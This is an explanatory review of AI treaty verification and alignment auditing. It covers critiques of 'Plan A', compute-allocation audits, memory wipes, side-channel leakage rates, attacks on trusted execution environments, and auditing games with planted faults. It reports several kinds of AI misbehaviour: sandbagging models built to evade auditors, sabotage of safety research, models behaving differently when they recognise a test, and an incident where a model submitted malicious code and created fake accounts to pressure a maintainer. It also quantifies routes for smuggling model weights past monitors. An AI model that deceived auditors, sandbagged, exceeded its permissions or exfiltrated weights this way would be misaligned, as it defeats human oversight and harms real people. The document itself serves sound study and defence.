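Other critics accepted that the monitoring might work and asked what governments would do with the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but gives no procedure for deciding which uses to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way.

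The critic doubts that either government would leave so much of its economy vulnerable to a rival without an agreed way to settle disputes. In nuclear deterrence, radar stations can detect a missile launch, but under Plan A the warning might depend on experts who disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous.

A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even the loose version would improve on the present. The critic answered that the looseness could stop governments from signing. Mutual destruction also deters only if both sides have enough to lose. If one economy depended much less on AI chips, its government might gain by destroying the chips on both sides, even if every monitoring device worked as designed.

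Another critic examined the officials who would have to decide whether a gap in the compute records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. Plan A's own appendix of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want their projects to succeed. In these cases, officials receive the warning and explain it away, much as governments have detected breaches of arms treaties and done little about them.

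This critic would add published standards of conduct for officials, such as telling the truth when it is against their interests and repairing harm. An outsider could hardly verify that officials had met these standards, because one who dismisses a warning in bad faith can leave the same record as one who makes an honest mistake. The standards might still be useful if they required officials to publish their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, because a later reviewer could check whether they had done so.

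The plan also does not verify governments' promise to keep some AI use private. Taps that let governments inspect AI traffic could let them read almost everything people do with AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would limit services that keep no user data to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while services that keep data could use the equivalent of 100 billion. Nothing would force governments to respect even that small private share. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. Zero-knowledge proofs that need less computation could make a larger share easier to offer, because the verifier could check messages without reading them.

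*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, December 2026) questions the order in which researchers are building these tools. Inference-only verification tries to establish that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, which suits a pause on all training. Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it, though without calling it useless. If governments agree to allow limited training, they will need to check how much training took place and of what kind, which is probably harder. Proof that a model produced a certain answer does not establish either. Plan A would eventually need such checks too, so a state that signed up expecting them to be ready later would be relying on research that might fail.

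The inference-only tools are not ready either. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for ordinary use. A state may therefore find a treaty more acceptable once the tools exist, even if they do not improve the chance of detecting cheating.

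AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes starting without the new equipment. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs and code. This avoids relying on untested hardware, but it assumes that the companies will not keep a second set of records or move work elsewhere, and that each government will accept a rival's inspectors learning a great deal.

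### Compute disclosures and the 6% figure

Several people who wrote Plan A have also worked on a promise that companies could make without a treaty. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas from about a week of work that they hoped criticism would turn into "a more battle-tested proposal". By November they had settled on verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the report.

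*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes four steps. The company first logs all the work on its chips, recording the chip-hours and, depending on the kind of work, details such as who ran it, which model it used and what data went in. It then converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into categories. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Idle chips get their own category.

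In the third step, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. The last step is the outside audit.

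The disclosures are meant to support a cap. In the proposal's example, a company cuts capabilities work from 64% of its compute to about 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. In their blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

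Dean and Larsen then attacked their own proposal and concluded that the basic version was not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to falsify a report that nobody acts on, but a cap gives it a strong reason to. The proposal assumes that the report covers all the compute a company uses, including compute outside the company, and that capabilities work appears under the right heading. Dean and Larsen list seven attacks and worry most about two, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because the categories have many borderline cases and staff under a cap will tend to choose the convenient category.

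Their repair is a stronger audit. With additional measures, they argue, the error could stay within about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat.

How useful that would be depends on what the 6% is a share of. If a company reports 15% for capabilities work and the error is six percentage points of its total compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% over the 15% cap. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share is at most 15.9%. A six-point error would not hide a cut from 64% to 20%, but it would be too large for enforcing a strict cap. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, six points is 12,000 chips, enough for the kind of violation that Baker and colleagues consider worth catching.

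The figure also has to cover two kinds of mistake. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor must confirm both that the compute they can see went where the company said and that there is no compute they cannot see. Suppose a company correctly reports that 15 of its 100 disclosed units went to capabilities work, but uses ten undisclosed units only for that purpose. The true share is 25 out of 110, or 23%. The auditor could check every entry in the logs and find nothing wrong. To keep the total error near 6%, the auditor would need evidence from outside the company, perhaps from chip suppliers and cloud providers.

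The 30 project descriptions help with the other kind of mistake. If all 30 projects are classified correctly, the rule for clean tests gives 95% confidence that less than about 10% of the compute in the sampled group is in the wrong category. In the illustration, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the compute after the cut, so the error from sampling that group would be at most about one percentage point of the total. Repeating the sample every two weeks would lower that limit further if the company's habits stayed the same.

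That calculation assumes that a reader can recognise capabilities work from a description the company wrote. It also leaves out the 51% of compute that serves customers. If a tenth of that were capabilities work, the error would grow by about five percentage points. Serving customers is hard to separate from capabilities work because companies can train new models on what their customers' models produce, and Lifland warns that a publicly available model could do research that gets back to the company.

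The audit may be unable to detect some adversaries. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership as risks that remain even with better reporting channels. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits meant to detect deception were not yet feasible. A full guarantee would therefore specify which of these adversaries the 6% covers and how often the error might exceed 6%.

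On Janssen's scale, the figure would count as "inferred", since it comes from an argument about audits that nobody has done. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail". A trial could raise the grade. One team at a company would hide a known amount of capabilities work in the records, and auditors who did not know the amount would try to estimate it.

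Restricting something other than compute would not avoid these problems. Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking companies' internal use of their newest models instead. But to show that it runs no forbidden model internally, a company must still account for all its chips, so hidden compute defeats that rule as well. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as Hubinger's proposal or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

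### Reviewers and their interests

An attack described on paper can refute a claim without being carried out. For example, removing the internal network would not by itself prevent training if the outer network is nearly as fast, and an engineer can check the speeds from the specifications. Many findings are less definite. The tenfold slowdown depends on an extrapolation from a much smaller training run, and the reviewer's first estimate of hidden traffic was too low by a factor of about 10,000. Reviews also need to be checked, and in this case the public exchange corrected mistakes on both sides.

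By Herley's argument, a review that finds no flaws proves little, and its value depends on how hard the reviewers looked. Many experts had been consulted on Plan A, but a self-described non-expert was the one who noticed that sampling could make resource-intensive proofs practical. A report that finds no flaws is more informative if it lists which assumptions the reviewers attacked, how long they spent on each and which documents they could see.

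Janssen considers a review compromised if the same party both advocates the plan and attacks it. Dean and Larsen's review of their own disclosures is compromised by that standard, but some of its findings are more doubtful than others. They had no obvious reason to invent the conclusion that their basic version fails. The 6% figure favours their proposal, so it needs an outsider's check more urgently. FlashProve raises a similar concern, because Anthropic built it and could one day use it to verify its own compliance. Anthropic has at least published the code, so others can try to break it.

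Outsiders also have interests. The critic who wanted standards of conduct was promoting a framework that contains them, and a researcher who hopes to build new monitoring equipment may benefit from a finding that existing equipment is inadequate. Janssen's rules exclude reviewers with a financial interest in carrying out the plan. An independent committee commissions the review. The plan's owners may correct factual errors but not soften the findings, and refusing access counts as a finding.

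The AI Futures Project has considered paying prizes for useful research that follows up on Plan A. Prizes could attract people who would not otherwise spend weeks on someone else's proposal. But if the proposal's authors fund the prizes and pick the winners, they can favour criticism of flaws that are easy to fix. A separate judge would reduce that risk. Someone would also have to pay for the less interesting work of checking assumptions that no critic has chosen to attack.

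## Experiments: auditing models with deliberately hidden faults

A paper review can show that an audit might miss a fault, but not how often it would. To measure that, an experimenter has to know in advance what faults a model has. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies models with planted faults. In an auditing game, a red team plants a fault and a blue team searches for it, and the experimenter counts how often the blue team misses it. If the red team also hands over some sound models, the experimenter can count false alarms too, which would expose an auditor who avoids misses by calling every model faulty.

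### One hidden objective, four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, even by exploiting the scorer's flaws, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four blue teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. The game included no sound model, so it could not measure false alarms.

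People can play an auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so these figures may overstate their ability.

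The agents needed both the interpretability tools and the data search to succeed. But the data search might help less in a real audit, because the red team had planted the objective partly with documents that described it. A fault that arises by accident may have no such documents.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in tests.

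The red team supplied five models: two that sandbagged and three that were sound. It also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

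The blue team caught one sandbagger, Oak, but concluded that the other, Cedar, was the only model fit to deploy. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging, although the rules rewarded high confidence and may have inflated these figures. One of the three, Yew, was an ordinary small model padded with inactive layers to make it look larger. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its weak performance suspicious.

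The red team had disproved the assumption that deliberate mistakes look deliberate. Cedar had learned to make the same mistakes a weaker model makes, so its transcripts contained no evidence that the mistakes were deliberate. In an earlier practice game with cruder models, the blue team had identified one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

White-box evidence was better, but the blue team did not trust it. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, but they also fired on double negatives in a model without hidden faults, and the blue team could not cleanly separate the two effects.

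In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the sound models. But it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. The team had run out of time to train Oak on that task, and Taylor and colleagues later found that this training raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

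Training sometimes also improved models with no hidden fault, in one case by ten points on a test of difficult science questions, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding anything. This may not matter to a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because the regulator can train the model on a correct answer, test it again and use the higher score. But correct answers are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might also resist the training better than the models in these experiments did.

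### Fifty-six models

AuditBench, a collection of models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, allows broader comparisons. It covers 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

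The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against admissions.

One white-box tool alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. The altered models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

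Better tools also helped less than they should have because the investigator used them badly. In two thirds of the attempts where one black-box tool was available, the investigator never tried it. A legal right to inspect a model's weights may likewise achieve little if inspectors lack the skill or time to use it.

The 58% is not the kind of detection rate a regulator needs. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether there is anything to find, and it can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty.

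### A clean sweep, and how much it proves

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing its models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two models without planted faults. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly.

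On its own, the agent found only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

Five models are too few to establish an error rate. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of sound models would still clear both 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding from auditors. Treutlein and colleagues present the result as evidence about overt sabotage only. It is useful as a minimum standard, since an audit that missed these models would have little value.

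| Game | Auditors | Access | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Weights and training data for three teams, black-box for one | By three teams | Not measured |
| Same model, replayed | AI agents | Chat, interpretability tools and training data | In 13% of attempts; 42% when pooled | Not measured |
| UK sandbagging game, first phase | One human team | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
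| UK sandbagging game, second phase | Same team | Also training the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| AuditBench | AI investigator | Chat, or chat with the best black-box tool | In 35.5% or 58.0% of attempts | Not measured |
| Overt saboteurs | One researcher with an AI agent | Test transcripts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Training data and white-box tools mattered most for the hidden objective, training access for Cedar, and varied prompts for most of AuditBench. The table can't be used to rank the kinds of access, because the faults and the auditors differ from row to row.

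### When faults are rare

A game from November 2026 included enough audits to roughly estimate both kinds of error, though the faults were in research, not in models. AI companies increasingly let models do safety research, which a misaligned model could sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert play the saboteur. The expert carried out 10 experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five auditors then made 104 audits, each of a single record. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, AI assistance, the complete record and the ability to rerun the code.

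The auditors estimated the chance that each record was sabotaged. Treating estimates of 54% or more as flags caught 51% of the sabotaged records but also flagged 31% of the honest ones. A threshold of 30% would have caught 82% of the sabotaged records but flagged 73% of the honest ones.

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 10,000 research projects a year and sabotage 1% of them. At the 54% threshold, auditors with these error rates would produce the following results:

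| | Sabotaged | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 3,069 | 3,120 |
| Passed | 49 | 6,831 | 6,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 3,120 flagged projects (1.6%) would be sabotaged, compared with 0.7% of those that passed. The estimated risk for a project was 1% before the audit, so either result would hardly change it enough to base a decision on. In the game, where about half the records were sabotaged, the same error rates mean that about 62% of flags are correct.

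The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31% to about 0.5% for half the flags to be right at a prevalence of 1%. By the rule for clean tests, showing that an audit was this accurate would take about 600 audits of honest projects without one false alarm. Shenoy and colleagues had 49 audits of honest records, and the UK game had three sound models, so these games were too small to show that an audit was accurate enough for rare faults, even if it was.

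Second opinions would help only up to a point. Of the 33 flaws in the sabotaged records, 16 were missed by every human auditor who had the chance to find them. The best AI models did better than individual people, even though the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, compared with 17% for the human auditors. Some of that difference could be luck, because there were only ten experiments.

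Two features of the game could make its results too pessimistic. The saboteur knew the honest result before starting, but a real saboteur might not. One person also did all the sabotage, so it may not be typical.

### Are planted faults realistic?

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. There are good reasons to expect either.

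Planting a fault usually takes brief, narrow training, which can leave traces in a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually might be more diffuse. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) also report in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits.

But a red team can train concealment directly into a model, as it did with Cedar. A model whose bad behaviour arose by accident might first have to reason about when and how to deceive, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Cedar may also have had no concept of itself as underperforming, in which case it had nothing to admit under questioning. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to detect in these respects than natural sandbaggers, but easier to correct by training.

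The method used to plant a fault affects how often an audit finds it. In AuditBench, with the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four training combinations and 22.2% for the hardest. A company that wanted its audit to look good could choose the easiest combination.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a model organism (a model with a planted fault) should show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and compute much like the original. Many existing model organisms fail the last two tests. For example, some trained only to answer "yes" or "no" could no longer explain their decisions, so auditors lost a normal way to question them.

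This damage can make a fault harder to find. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one white-box tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). By contrast, training on documents about the behaviour left traces in the models' internal activity that could make some tools look better than they are. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the altered weights with the original ones, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but restores much of the model's normal character.

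Making test models more natural would not make them strategic. Prasanna and colleagues propose a way to audit a model that might deceive direct tests. The auditor trains a weaker model, the student, on the suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. The student may pick up the fault without the ability to hide it. If it doesn't pick up the fault, it may at least be a more capable model that people can trust.

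Prasanna and colleagues tried this on 14 AuditBench models. Under the most direct questioning, the originals admitted their planted behaviour in about 22% of answers, and their students in up to 65% on average. To check for false admissions, they also trained a student on a model with no planted fault. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this student made a false admission in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, promoting itself and making users emotionally attached, the rate reached 16.5%.

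Most of the benefit disappeared when the student came from a different base model. An auditor would therefore need an earlier version of the model being audited, which usually only the developer has. The AuditBench models also hide their behaviour habitually rather than strategically, so the experiment does not show that the method would work on models that hide it strategically, which are its intended targets.

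### Models that recognise a test

A strategic model could pass an audit by recognising that it was being audited. A saboteur in Anthropic's game came close to doing this. When an employee in a test scenario pressed it to release a model without authorisation, it considered whether the situation was real or a test, then refused. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the auditor could still identify the saboteur because its written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage.

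The question also arises with models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. In July 2026, AISI discovered a natural fault in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 while testing its hacking skills on a simulated network with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

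AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate.

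A model's overall attack rate in tests can understate how often it would attack in real use, because it may hold back when it recognises a test. Suppose a newer model attacks in five of 100 simulated runs and writes in 60 that it is being tested. If it attacks in none of those 60, its attack rate in the other 40 is 12.5%, which would be a better guide to its behaviour in real use than the overall 5%. Even 12.5% could be too low, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

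Bad behaviour in a test that the model recognises as a test is easier to interpret. A model's belief that its victims were simulated may not excuse an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reached this belief by invalid reasoning, and in the original incident the people were real. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

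Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude models would continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Opus 4.7's result could mean that it would not sabotage real work, or that it knew the work was not real.

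Auditors could make their tests more realistic, perhaps by basing them on records of real use, and could read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They should at least report how often the model mentioned being tested and how it behaved in the runs where it didn't.

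## Experiments: testing verification hardware and protocols

Researchers can test inspection equipment with a similar game, in which one team builds a device and another tries to cheat it. Most of the equipment in AI treaty proposals has not been tested this way, and its builders are still finding out whether it works when nobody cheats. Independent attackers have broken two older approaches, trusted execution environments and logs of training runs.

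### Clearing a computer's memory

A verifier may want to check that a rack of AI chips holds no data left over from a secret training run. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of the challenge method, in which the prover must fill its memory with specified numbers and return the ones the verifier asks for.

A cheat might discard the numbers and calculate each one again on request. The engineers therefore derive each number from earlier ones, so that recreating it takes a long series of calculations, and they set a deadline for answering. The processor in their tests could do 40.9 million calculations a second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond deadline. The method stores only numbers that take at least 65,536 calculations to recreate, so this processor would answer too late. A hidden processor slightly more than 1.6 times as fast would answer in time, unless the verifier shortened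 the deadline or made the numbers harder to recreate.

This protection makes the wipe slower. Filling 130 gibibytes would take about 61 hours, because the prover has to calculate 9.1 trillion numbers to get the 4.4 billion suitable ones it needs. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel is much faster. Amodo Design estimates 43 minutes for all the working memory in one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a rack contains many such trays. The firm's first published times were wrong because the calculation omitted part of the requirement that every stored number be hard to recreate.

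The 24 hours reported for clearing a rack is also an estimate. The engineers erased a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with two gigabytes of memory, and its attached drive. They also measured calculation speeds on a server with H200 chips and filled a one-terabyte drive. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Its maker advertised 4,000 megabytes a second, but the average speed was less than a twentieth of that. At the measured speed, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might be faster.

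The figure of more than 100 terabytes left uncleared comes from Plan A's outside reviewer. Drives contain spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach, and the reviewer read the firm's estimates as implying about 110 terabytes of it per rack. A prover would have to reprogram the drives to use it. If that reading is right, the spare capacity could hold at least five copies of the 10 to 20 terabytes that a very large training run carries from one step to the next.

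One of Plan A's authors suggested keeping the drives outside the racks and loading approved models from a separate store after each wipe, which would solve both problems. A 43-minute daily wipe would take up 3% of a rack's time, while a 24-hour one would leave no time for work. If governments also limit each rack to 10 megabytes per second, a full set of corrections takes about 28 hours to send, so daily wipes may be frequent enough to obstruct training. Some proposals for slowing training involve wipes every few minutes, which are still not feasible.

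The repaired plan assumes that no rack contains a hidden drive. The prover must also wipe all devices at the same time, because otherwise it could move data from one to another. The engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe network switches. They expect to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, which is too little for a large model but enough for a small addition to one. Their tests suggest that the method can run at a tolerable speed without drives, but no one tried to cheat in those tests, so they do not show how well it would work against a prover that does.

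### Signals that bypass the taps

Memory wipes and network taps can't prevent a leak through an unmonitored route. A side channel is an unintended route for information, such as radio waves, vibration or changes in power draw. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week desk study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects leakage rates that other researchers measured. The last column of the table below adds how long a one-terabyte model would take to leak at each rate.

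| Route | Measured rate (bits per second) | Equipment | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from memory chips, at close range | 300,000 | Ordinary computer parts | 10 months |
| The same signals through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | Ordinary computer parts | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound through 0.7 m of air | 800,000 | Purpose-built | 4 months |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 million | Purpose-built | 5 days |
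| Power line, by varying a processor's power use | 1,000 | Software only | 250 years |
| Magnetic signals through a metal cage | 40 | Ordinary processor | 6,300 years |

The steel experiment used clean, flat surfaces and a coupling gel, so a hidden transmitter in a server room might do worse. Power lines can carry several million bits per second if the prover installs a transmitter, compared with 1,000 bits per second if the prover uses only software.

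The defences rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information as C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of the frequency band, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or broadcast noise to raise N. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide band to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Because the verifier generates the noise, it can also subtract it from its own sensor readings and look for whatever remains.

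Power cables show why one defence is not enough. Commercial filters built to military standards still let low frequencies through. MIRI calculates that each cable could then leak 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second, and that the 64 cables supplying a group of eight racks could leak up to 4.3 million. The target for the group is a few thousand. Adding noise should cut the leak to tens of bits per second per cable, which would meet the target if the calculation holds in practice.

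A low limit for each group may still permit a large leak from the whole site. With 72 chips to a rack, the 200,000 chips in Cankaya's example would fill about 350 groups. If each group leaked 5,000 bits per second and sent a different piece of the same file, a one-terabyte model would leave the site in less than two months. The building would therefore need a second barrier that limits the total leak.

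The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, at most 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections, which could cost far more. Dismantling ten racks to search for transmitters would put about $40 million of hardware at risk. If 5% of a large site's racks contained a transmitter, ten racks chosen at random would include at least one of them only 40% of the time, and the inspectors would still have to find the device. The study offers only an intuition that a capable agency would find it.

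MIRI is optimistic mainly because it also assumes a prover that would find it unacceptable to be caught even once. A moderate chance of detection may then be enough to deter it. Nobody has built the proposed defences as a complete system. According to the study, governments would probably want to build a prototype and have a red team attack it before trusting the design.

### Physical attacks on sealed chips

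Trusted execution environments are commercial products, so attackers have had more opportunity to study them. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on them. Each required physical access to the server to place a small device between the processor and its memory.

The first, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory. Then WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to certify what code it runs, for under $1,000. The same researchers' follow-up, TEE.fail, stayed within that budget but worked on newer memory and newer Intel and AMD processors. With stolen keys, the team could also undermine the certificates for Nvidia's protected AI computing without breaking into the AI chip.

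The certificate failed as a guarantee because a verifier could receive a valid signature stating that a program was running in a sealed area when it was not. The products had relied on memory encryption alone to stop someone with access to the memory's connections. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside the products' threat model.

That answer may satisfy a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company and mainly fears remote hackers. It is little help to the verifier of an AI treaty, because the prover owns the building and can work on the servers for years. Stealing a key also does more damage than opening one machine, since the thief may be able to sign false certificates for work done elsewhere until the manufacturer cancels the key.

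Intel and AMD had both chosen a fast form of memory encryption that lacks some of the checks in earlier, slower designs, and these attacks exploited that choice. A chip with stronger checks might resist the same devices, so the attacks do not show that every sealed chip would fail. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that certifies the chip's work. Anyone could inspect the second processor's design. Plan A's reviewer found little sign of progress on the proposal since the initial paper.

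An auditor could still use today's products if a trusted third party guards the room where they are kept. Seth and Sankarapu's scheme for examining a model's internals would need such a guard if the developer might tamper with the hardware.

### The history of proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to show that someone had trained a model. The developer keeps a training log with checkpoints of the weights saved at intervals, and a verifier recomputes the training between some of these checkpoints. This could settle an ownership dispute, because a thief who copied only the finished model would not have the log.

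The scheme had no cryptographic proof of security. Its inventors argued from experiments that faking a training history would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. A year later, Rui Zhang and colleagues faked histories with less computation by using slightly altered training data.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues, several of whom had helped invent the scheme, found that the existing attacks either could not be reproduced or worked only against weak settings, which a verifier could change. They then devised attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They concluded that proving such a scheme secure would require a better theory of how training works.

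The first round of attacks, by Zhang and colleagues, showed that certain versions of the scheme were unsafe, which left room for a repair. The second, by Fang and colleagues, undermined the assumption behind all the versions that faking a training history takes a lot of computation.

Later work aimed to give the developer less freedom. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. It also uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just learned from. If the saved model shows no such improvement on data listed in the training log, the log is suspect. The paper's checks caught all the attacks then known from work on proof-of-learning, but an attacker who knows the checks can look for new attacks.

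Another weakness was the tolerance for rounding differences between chips, which Thudi and colleagues also exploited to forge training logs. In a 2024 trial, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed the need for this tolerance by controlling the rounding so that three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same trained model. Their largest model had 117 million weights, several thousand times fewer than a model with a trillion.

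A verifier could combine these repairs today, but nobody has shown that the combination is secure for a frontier training run. A zero-knowledge proof of training would give a firmer guarantee. Its supporters estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. FlashProve, the system that proves which model generated a reply, does not cover training.

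### Prototypes that await a red team

Amodo Design is also building a pilot system for recomputation. The system combines network taps on a rack of H200 chips with a method called DiFR, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In the text version of DiFR, the verifier reruns the model with the same random numbers and compares the words the model chooses with the recorded answer. Rounding differences change a word only occasionally, so frequent changes suggest the prover used another model.

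DiFR therefore does not require an exact match, as Cankaya's design does. This makes the pilot easier to build but leaves some room for cheating. Plan A's reviewer measured a similar gap while testing zero-knowledge proofs on small models. The proofs ran about ten times faster with whole numbers than with the chip's own arithmetic, but the model's most likely next word sometimes differed between the two versions. A prover could exploit this difference to hide about 0.3 bits of information in each token.

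If the data centre in Cankaya's example wrote 1,000 tokens for each of its 17 billion daily requests, an allowance of 0.3 bits per token would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than two days, with every answer passing the check. The allowance under DiFR may be larger or smaller, and a red team could measure it.

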